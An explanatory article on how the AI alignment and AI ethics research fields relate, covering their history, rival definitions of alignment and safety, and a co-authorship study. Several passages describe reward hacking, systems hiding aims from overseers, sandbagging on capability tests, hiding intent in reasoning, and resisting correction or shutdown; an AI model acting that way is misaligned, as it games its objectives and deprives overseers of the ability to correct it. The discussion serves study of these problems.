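# AI Alignment and AI Ethics: How the Two Research Fields Relate

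## Where AI alignment and AI ethics come from and what their terms mean

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims or values that people intend. People disagree about which aims or whose values these should be. AI ethics studies the moral and social effects of AI, including fairness, accountability, transparency and power. Both fields aim to prevent harm from AI, but they grew out of different disciplines and their researchers mostly publish separately. AI safety is the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, and most authors count alignment as part of it.

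A typical case in AI ethics is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of past data in which most candidates were men. The tool learned to rate men above women, and the company dropped it. Researchers in AI ethics ask whom such a tool harms, what would count as treating applicants fairly, and who is responsible for the result. A typical case in alignment is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle indefinitely, crashing into the same targets, because that earned more reward. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, and they ask how to specify an objective that a capable system cannot satisfy in a way nobody wanted.

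In both failures, the system did well on the measure its makers had chosen, but that measure was a poor stand-in for what they wanted. The boat harmed nobody and only failed to do what its designers wanted, whereas a biased hiring tool harms applicants, who had no say in its design.

### From computer ethics to the fairness conferences

Historians of computer ethics usually begin with Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Around 1950 he wrote about what automatic machines would do to workers. He also anticipated alignment research when he warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

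Computer ethics became an academic subject in the 1970s and 1980s, among philosophers and computer scientists who worried about privacy, ownership of software, and responsibility for its failures. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems. A system may adopt a prejudice that already exists in society, technical limits may skew its results, or bias may emerge only when people use the system in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

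Machine ethics, which took shape in the mid-2000s, studies how to build a machine that itself acts morally. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen explained the problem to a wider public in their book *Moral Machines*. AI ethics grew partly out of this work, which is very close to alignment. In *AI Alignment*, a long survey of alignment research, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) count machine ethics as a branch of alignment that tries to instil moral values, while most alignment work aims at human preferences of any kind.

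In the 2010s, research on algorithmic bias shaped AI ethics into its present form. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The program's maker replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true. Statisticians soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups and also produce equal rates of false alarms and misses. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice about which kind of fairness to give up.

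After about four years, workshops on such questions grew into a conference, now called ACM FAccT and then called FAT*. It first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, and aimed to bring together computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and others. The organisers expected more than 450 people, and the programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. One prize-winning paper worked out how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. Another examined a risk score for screening calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), open with a paper on discrimination in targeted online advertising and include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial face-analysis programs were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Google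 and Facebook Research helped fund the conference. The conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. The field's other main venue, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also first met in 2018.

### From thinking machines to "AI alignment"

The worry behind alignment is nearly as old as electronic computing. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 wrote of thinking machines that would "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still,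 and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, acknowledge that most of this early thought was speculation, with no formal framework or observations behind it. They attribute the change to two people in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such systems and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. As for whose values it should follow,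 he proposed that it do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, insofar as their wishes then agreed, but he left open how much agreement would be needed.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. One of its main subjects was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) assembled an argument that still motivates much alignment research. Its first premise is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so intelligence alone does not make a system benevolent. Its second is that a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system has reason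 to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interferes. Limiting the order to one million paperclips does not help much, because the system can always become more certain that it has made a million by counting again, and it could use up the planet's resources in doing so.

The weak point in this argument is the step from possible goals to likely ones. Burden and colleagues report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observes that most conceivable aeroplanes have at least one open window, but that this doesn't make open windows likely in real aeroplanes, because engineers select for closed ones. Similarly, the fact that most possible goals would make a powerful system dangerous is little evidence of which goals developers will choose and test for. Burden and colleagues accept the logic but think the danger remains plausible, partly because a system might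 become good at hiding its aims before anyone notices and corrects them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, helped bring the subject into mainstream research. He proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain about those preferences, and learn them from what people do. A machine built that way has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about what people want. In January 2015 he and two co-authors published a list of research priorities alongside an open letter whose signers asked AI scientists to work on making AI beneficial to society as well as more powerful.

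Accounts differ on when the field of AI alignment got its name. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares credit the term "AI alignment problem" to a 2014 paper on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown, in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But MIRI's announcement of that paper, *New paper* (2014), placed it in "Friendly AI research". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, though the version now in circulation cites work from 2015, so the wording may be later. Jha and colleagues find the noun phrase "AI alignment" only from about 2016. The adjective probably came into use at MIRI around 2014, and the phrase probably became the field's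 name a year or two later.

Two movements outside computer science influenced who entered alignment research and who funded it. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement first became known for donations to global health charities, and its donors later funded a large share of alignment research. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Its supporters give great weight to preventing human extinction even when the probability looks small, which led many of them to AI. Critics in AI ethics emphasized both connections in the public dispute of 2023.

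### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) took the subject in a more practical direction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought talk of superintelligence tended to produce needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents instead. They defined an accident as a situation where a designer had some objective or task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted five research problems by the point at which things go wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

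| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
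| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Robustness to distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects illustrate the difficulty. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else it should leave alone. The designer could instead penalise the robot according to how far the room's present state is from its initial state, but the robot would then also resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including those that other people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered measuring change against the future that would follow if the robot adopted a passive policy, such as standing still. This excludes whatever would have happened anyway, but it fails when inaction is itself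 harmful, as it may be for a robot carrying a heavy box.

They also considered penalising the robot's potential influence on its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing measure, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future states, or roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens to it. It doesn't measure the size of the agent's effects, so a robot that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses gets only one bit of empowerment from that button.

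Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects are only a proxy for harm to the interests of others, and that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. Deciding whose interests count and how to weigh them is a standard question of AI ethics. They did not pursue this question far, and they set aside privacy, fairness, economics and policy, though they wrote that they strongly supported work on those subjects.

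In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024), who worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, returned to what the agenda had set aside. They matched three of its five problems to real incidents. Their example for safe exploration was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify the woman, who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on their operators afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, whereas a technical reading would call this a case of absent supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but did not, having come to rely on it too much.

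Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM built with a hospital in Houston. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented IBM from using patient records, so it trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. But there were too few cases to change the system's recommendations.

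Raji and Dobbe concluded from these cases that investigators seldom trace such failures to a technical malfunction alone. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which considers a system together with the people, institutions and conditions in which it is used. The Uber and Tesla cases are good evidence for one part of this view, that a means of stopping a machine helps little if nobody is ready to use it. The cases cannot show how common such causes are, because Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of incidents to fit the definitions. They also left out reward hacking, the problem on the list closest to Bostrom's paperclips.

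### What the names cover

Researchers draw the borders between these fields in incompatible ways. Ji and colleagues treat alignment as a significant portion of AI safety. They place fairness and machine ethics under "ethicality", an objective of alignment research alongside robustness, interpretability and controllability, so much of AI ethics falls within alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, does the reverse and makes AI safety one section of a work on ethics. Others use "alignment" to cover both fields. Jha and colleagues find the term used both for preventing a takeover by future systems and for keeping present ones from worsening social ills.

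Chatbots have made the terms more confusing. In 2022, OpenAI researchers who trained language models to follow instructions described models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful output as "not aligned with their users". Until then, toxic output had been mainly a subject for AI ethics. The meaning of "safety" has also broadened, from preventing accidents in 2016 to include monitoring AI systems and their effects on society. Most studies that count papers or co-authors compare AI ethics with AI safety, so their safety figures include people who work on robustness or security and may never have worked on alignment.

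Researchers in both fields nevertheless say they want much the same thing, AI that benefits human beings and stays under human control. Soares and Fallenstein wanted advanced systems to be "aligned with human interests". They added in a footnote that "sentient beings" would be more careful wording, since they did not want humans to gain at the expense of animals or sentient machines. Ji and colleagues require that a system's actions "remain subject to human oversight and intervention".

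In AI ethics, the European Commission's expert group listed "human agency and oversight" first among the seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines. Raji and Dobbe ask for broad deliberation over safety requirements and "meaningful forms of dissent across affected communities", and object to leaving these requirements to a small group of developers and entrepreneurs. In alignment research, the human in control is usually a developer or operator who can correct the system or switch it off, while Raji and Dobbe also want the people affected by the system to have a say over the developer.

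## How conceptual studies define the two fields

To count how often the two fields work together, researchers must first decide who belongs to each, but they dispute the definitions. Several philosophers and computer scientists have therefore studied these definitions. They use conceptual analysis to work out what a term covers, which cases a definition includes, and whether two aims could conflict. This method cannot show how many researchers hold a given definition or how often a possible conflict arises in practice.

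Jha and colleagues think this conceptual work has to come before any counting. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used counts in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to show that the two groups of researchers mostly work separately, but counts cannot show whether the groups' aims conflict. Jha and colleagues therefore call the paper's proposals for unifying the fields premature.

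### Three meanings of "AI alignment"

Alignment is a relation between two things, so Jha and colleagues ask of every definition what researchers are trying to align and what they are trying to align it to. Most public debate is about the second question. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has listed several possible answers to it, from instructions to values. Jha and colleagues add that researchers also disagree about the first question, often without noticing, and they describe three ideals that are all called AI alignment.

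The simplest definition of alignment is task reliability. A system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Aligning a system is then hardly different from making it good at its task. Researchers who pursue this ideal try to make a system's measurable behaviour on a task match its developers' intentions. OpenAI's complaint in 2022 that its models were "not aligned with their users" fits this definition, as does work on making a program describe images accurately.

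The second ideal is social judiciousness. A system falls short of it when its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under this ideal, alignment applies to the deployed system together with the people around it, and the standard comes from outside the company that built the system. Jha and colleagues associate this ideal with AI ethics, although many people who hold it never call it alignment.

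They separate two ways a system can fail by this standard. It may reproduce faults in its training data, or powerful people may use it for bad ends. Buolamwini and Gebru found racial bias in face-analysis programs including IBM's, and IBM had also tested face recognition within the New York police. More varied training photographs would help with the bias but not with misuse, and a program that recognises darker-skinned people more accurately could make it easier for police to target them.

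Takeover avoidance, the third ideal, concerns future systems far more capable than today's. Jha and colleagues call a system misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Researchers want the outcomes such a system pursues to leave people in control. The worry is essentially Bostrom's, with the further point that a system cleverer than its overseers would have reason to hide objectionable aims until the overseers could no longer interfere. Because nobody has a generally superhuman system to experiment on, researchers study stand-ins, such as the apparent preferences of current models.

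A video recommender whose makers want it to maximise clicks gets a different verdict under each ideal.

| Ideal | What researchers try to align | What they try to align it to | Verdict on the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on a task | The developer's intentions | Aligned, if people click more |
| Social judiciousness | The system in use, with the people around it | A moral or social standard from outside | Misaligned, if viewers become addicted or polarised |
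| Takeover avoidance | What an advanced system steers the world towards | Any target that leaves people in control | Little concern today, but misaligned if a far more capable successor resisted correction in order to get more clicks |

The example also shows that the third ideal's name does not quite match its definition. If the recommender learned to make viewers' tastes more predictable because predictable viewers click more, it would be optimising for an undesirable effect in the real world. It would therefore be misaligned under a literal reading of the definition, even though it had not taken over anything. The boundaries between the ideals are less sharp than the table suggests.

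### Whether the three ideals compete

Someone could want all three ideals, but Jha and colleagues argue that developers cannot always achieve them together, because a change that serves one may hinder another. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. People who care about social judiciousness want less of it because false statements spread misinformation. People who worry about takeover may object to reducing it without specific countermeasures, because a more accurate model may also have more information about its own situation, including whether someone is testing it. If the model had aims of its own, it could use that information to deceive its overseers or to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

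The weak step in this argument is the inference that a model that makes fewer false statements knows more about its own situation. A developer can also reduce hallucination by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, or by having it look things up. Neither obviously teaches the model about its own circumstances, and a model that reports its uncertainty honestly might be easier to supervise. Jha and colleagues don't measure how often interventions against hallucination increase the abilities a scheming system would need, and they list this as an open question. Their argument shows that the ideals could conflict over hallucination, but not that they usually do.

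The case reflects a more general distinction between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. A predictive-policing program that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data does harm because it is bad at its task, while a system that takes control from people does harm because it is very good at something. Making systems more capable may reduce the first kind of harm and increase the second. Social judiciousness involves both kinds, since its adherents also worry about programs that are too persuasive.

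Checking that a system does what people want is also much easier in practice than checking that it avoids what they don't want, although the two are equivalent in formal logic. A developer can test whether a model solves mathematics problems, but cannot list everything it ought not to do. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, for instance, hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. Similarly, training a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable may teach it to hide its intent while some of the bad behaviour remains. OpenAI researchers reported this problem in 2025, so it is a better-supported example of conflict than hallucination.

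Jha and colleagues answer two objections to the claim that the ideals compete. One is that a single broad concept of alignment covers everyone's concerns. They reply that if an intervention advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can unite them, just as nothing can be red all over and green all over. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that health is not a single aim, since a drug may help the heart and damage the liver. Such conflicts force people to set priorities among the parts of an aim, but they don't rule out a common aim. The two fields could therefore compete over technical work and still share the purpose of benefiting people.

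The other objection is that conflicts do occur but are rare. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible, and agree that some work serves several ideals at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data and testing by outside evaluators. Yet an evaluator who checks whether a model can copy itself to other computers learns nothing about its demographic biases. The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "alignment with human intent" without specifying which of these an auditor should look for. Jha and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims the ideals mostly agree needs a positive argument for it. The same could be said of anyone who claims they often conflict, since a handful of possible cases doesn't show how common agreement or conflict is.

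They recommend that authors state what they are trying to align and to what, and that large conferences create separate submission tracks and reviewer groups for the different kinds of alignment work.

### Whether "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, recommend nearly the opposite, that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues. They argue that a research project belongs to AI safety, the wider field, if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this definition the Safety Conception.

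Most researchers would probably agree if asked. But philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one they actually use to sort cases, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the two differ here. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many safety researchers discuss their work, is the risk that powerful misaligned systems pose to civilisation. A 2024 study described the AI safety community as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the definition behind such statements the Catastrophic Conception. Under this definition, AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and work on bias, privacy and misinformation is marginal to the field or outside it.

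They choose between definitions by asking what it would be best for the term to mean, a method called conceptual engineering. They propose that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the research that everyone recognises as AI safety forms one field, and should help reduce the harm that AI systems do.

The Catastrophic Conception meets the first standard poorly, because much central safety research has no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers who study how a model produces its outputs, or how to make it withstand attacks, experiment on present systems, and their methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. Small and large harms can also share causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition that would make AI safety a branch of engineering,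 because it would exclude Bostrom's argument about power-seeking machines, which uses no engineering methods.

To apply the second standard, they imagine research communities organised around each definition. In one, funders and governments rank every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. In another, funders and governments automatically rank work on present or lesser harms lower, and leave experts on those harms out of political discussions. The first community should prevent more harm. The second would also favour researchers who can present an experiment on today's models as helping to prevent future catastrophe, even if others had done much the same experiment. In that community, a company could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation now.

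Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the possible objection that the first community would neglect catastrophe by saying that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect that it doesn't, but they give no estimate.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because a community that ranks projects by the harm they prevent will, almost by definition, prevent more harm than communities that use any other rule. The hard question is whether a broader name would make real funders and committees rank projects that way. A specialised field might attract people and money that a general one would not. The definition also does little to settle priorities, since someone who expects an AI catastrophe could accept it and still spend nearly the whole budget on preventing one.

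On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, research that aims to stop a hiring tool from marking down women is AI safety research and should compete for safety funding on equal terms. They also hold that experts on bias belong in political discussions of AI safety, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on toxic output should follow work on the inner mechanisms of models.

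AI safety would not absorb all of AI ethics, however. Safety researchers assume that some outcome is harmful and that they can measure it, whereas ethicists may dispute both assumptions. Whether a company has the right to rank applicants by machine is a question about power and legitimacy. The company may owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if giving one prevents no future harm, and holding someone accountable is primarily a matter of justice for the people already harmed. The phrase "ethical AI" can also have a narrow sense within AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of approaches to safety, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use it for attempts to instil human goals and moral principles in a system.

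Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) offer evidence in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the Catastrophic Conception misdescribes what researchers publish. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed references from eleven influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the work on corrigibility. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that tying safety to extinction shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

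Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favoured this result. Their search terms included "robust", which engineers use constantly, and their databases left out the forums and most of the preprints where people worried about AI takeover tend to publish. They acknowledge this omission. The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but much weaker evidence about what self-described AI safety researchers mostly do.

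### The case for keeping "safety" narrower

Engineers had a settled definition of "safety" before either field adopted the word. In aviation or nuclear power, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from this definition and find that people who talk about AI have broadened it in two ways. They now apply "safety" to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Psychologists call this concept creep. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, but now also covers shunning a colleague at work.

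Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk includes more than death, which has always been the central concern of safety engineers. It also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create a worthwhile future, which engineers did not traditionally assess. If Fearnley and Habli are right, neither camp can say that its meaning of "safety" is the original one.

They do not say whether the expansion is good on balance. It encourages developers to look at more of the ways a system can do harm, and to state which harms they have dealt with. It can also overload the field. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers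 who have lost their jobs.

Fearnley and Habli see some value in keeping safety and ethics apart, even imperfectly, because the distinction helps people assign responsibility and choose methods. They warn that companies that blur safety with other good qualities can present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had a similar worry about a definition that is too narrow. Companies can evidently exploit both broad and narrow definitions, which weakens this risk as a reason for choosing between them.

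Some authors object to putting alignment inside safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses a distinction from safety engineering between requiring a system to do what its makers intend and requiring it to do no harm. If alignment means meeting the makers' intent, an aligned system can be dangerous, as the recommender shows. *Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly separates safety from moral behaviour, calling the two "conceptually independent". By contrast, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm. On that definition, a criminal's deliberate use of a chatbot is a security matter, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research to prevent it as safety research.

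### Stereotypes and actual differences

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, discuss the people who hold these definitions rather than the definitions themselves. They start with the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the angry response from researchers who thought it ignored harm that AI companies were already doing. They use the capitalized terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" for the stereotypes of the two sides in this dispute. Their "Alignment" includes what others call AI safety, so they are comparing two public camps rather than two precisely defined fields.

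According to the stereotype, people in Ethics care about present social harms, blame them on prejudice and inequality, and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype. People in Alignment care about human extinction, treat it as a technical problem, and believe the hype. People in Alignment also think that competition between countries and companies limits individual developers' influence over the future, while people in Ethics hold developers responsible for what they build.

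Bristow and colleagues think some real differences lie behind the divide between the two fields. The deepest is probably over how likely autonomous systems that nobody can control are. Alignment researchers generally expect such systems to become possible eventually, while Ethics researchers consider them very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to many others about urgency, money and regulation, and about whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two groups also differ in values. Alignment research reflects a mainly utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics research gives priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. The groups also come from different academic cultures and have often had little contact.

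The two groups also have more in common than the stereotypes suggest. Both believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Both fear that flaws built into the technology now will be hard to remove later. Many people belong to neither camp. Bristow and colleagues mention security professionals, advocates of open-source software and people who want AI development to go faster, and they observe that both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI include left-wing and right-wing people.

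Their list of actual differences is still close to the stereotypes they set out to correct. They mainly succeed in refuting the idea that everyone belongs to one of two camps with nothing in common. They based their account on articles, open letters and social media posts, not on a sample of researchers, and withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every claim. They inferred each camp's values from its research.

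Bristow and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who observed that people can share the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of what justice requires. Likewise, someone can accept the general concept of AI safety but reject the conception longtermists favour, which includes a particular view of superintelligence and the human future. Criticism of longtermism therefore doesn't settle whether research on controlling powerful systems is worth doing.

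They also criticize the usual terms. "Near-term" is inaccurate for discrimination because discrimination will not end soon. Using "ethics" for only one camp obscures that longtermism is also a moral view. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing does not threaten anyone's safety, and "misalignment" understates the harm when a program causes someone to lose a job.

### Disagreements about words, facts and values

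A dispute is merely verbal when the parties differ only in how they use a word. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Verbal Disputes* that recognising such a dispute is progress, because people can then either agree or see more clearly what they disagree about. One test is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

The three verdicts on the recommender no longer conflict when they are stated without the word "alignment". Everyone can accept that it earns clicks, harms some viewers, and is not trying to take control of anything. Much of the dispute over whether research on bias counts as safety research also disappears without the phrase "AI safety". People can still disagree about which projects deserve the money set aside for AI safety and which experts governments should consult, and the choice of words can matter when those decisions depend on it.

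Other disagreements are about facts, so agreeing on terms would not settle them. One is whether anyone will build a system that people cannot control, and another is whether making models more truthful also makes them better at deception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to a third, which affects nearly all experimental work on catastrophic risk: whether lessons from present systems will apply to very different future ones. Evidence could change minds on all three, though on the first it might come too late to be useful.

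Jha and colleagues treat the dispute over takeover as factual. They reason that almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must find it implausible. That doesn't follow, because people can agree on the odds and still choose different priorities. Of two people who both put the chance of a takeover this century at one in a hundred, one might spend her career on preventing it because so many lives are at stake, while the other might work on biased hiring or policing because he thinks people who are already being treated unjustly have the stronger claim. Better evidence about the odds would not settle their disagreement, which is over how to weigh a small chance of everyone's death against an injustice that some people are suffering now. Bristow and colleagues likewise hold that the camps differ in values whatever probability they give to catastrophe.

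## Who works with whom: studies of co-authorship

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used author lists from large conferences to measure how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers write papers together. Their study covers AI safety as a whole, not just alignment, and they use "alignment" for the goal they think both fields share.

The researchers chose co-authorship over citations because citations are harder to interpret. A scholar may cite a paper to build on it, attack it or fill out a list, but co-authors have normally worked together on their paper.

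### How Roytburg and Miller labelled papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences covered AI and machine learning in general, and five covered language processing. The other three were FAccT and AIES, the main ethics conferences, and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review, and this affects the two fields differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself and that its newest research often appears in preprints and blog posts.

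To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of each field and kept the nearly 12,000 papers that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers and the ethics list 80% of the ethics papers, but the lists also let in 41% and 56%, respectively, of the papers they should have rejected. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, by whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

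They then used the keywords again to label the papers. Each paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by the total number of terms it matches from the two lists. Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75, so it is mixed. In total, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

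These labels reflect a paper's vocabulary more than its field. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "misinformation" and "human-in-the-loop". A paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants could therefore count as safety research, and one on keeping a person in charge of an autonomous system could count as ethics. Gemini had also assigned each paper it kept to one field based on its main topic, which might have made a better label.

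Most authors appeared only once, and Roytburg and Miller dropped them from the author network because it would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed, meaning they had used terms from both lists. This overlap is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

If each author picked two papers at random from the 6,442, about 59% of authors would be mixed, compared with the actual 51%, and the share would be higher still with more papers. Authors therefore keep to one vocabulary more than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin. Either many of them work on both kinds of problem, or the keywords are a poor guide to what they work on. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the mixed authors, because one stray term is enough to classify someone as mixed.

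### How often researchers stay within their own field

Homophily is the share of collaborations between researchers in the same group. Roytburg and Miller measured it in a network where each author is a point and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper with two authors in the network produces one link, while a paper with ten produces 45, so large teams strongly influence the result.

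Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship links connect researchers in the same field, a measure called homophily. The share is 73.5% among links that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% among links that involve an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall rate because each link between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total.

The reported rates imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. Safety researchers take part in 64 of these links, and about 73% of those are with other safety researchers. Ethics researchers take part in 53, and about 68% of those are with other ethics researchers.

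Even if the two groups mixed freely, many links would fall within each group. The 100 links have 200 ends, of which about 111 belong to safety researchers and 89 to ethics researchers. If the ends paired up at random, about 31 links would join two safety researchers and 20 would join two ethics researchers, so homophily (the share of links within a group) would be about 51%. The network has 17 links between the groups, compared with about 49 expected from random mixing.

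Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two null models, randomised versions in which group membership makes no difference to who is linked with whom. In one, they kept every link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network's homophily was higher than chance could plausibly explain under either.

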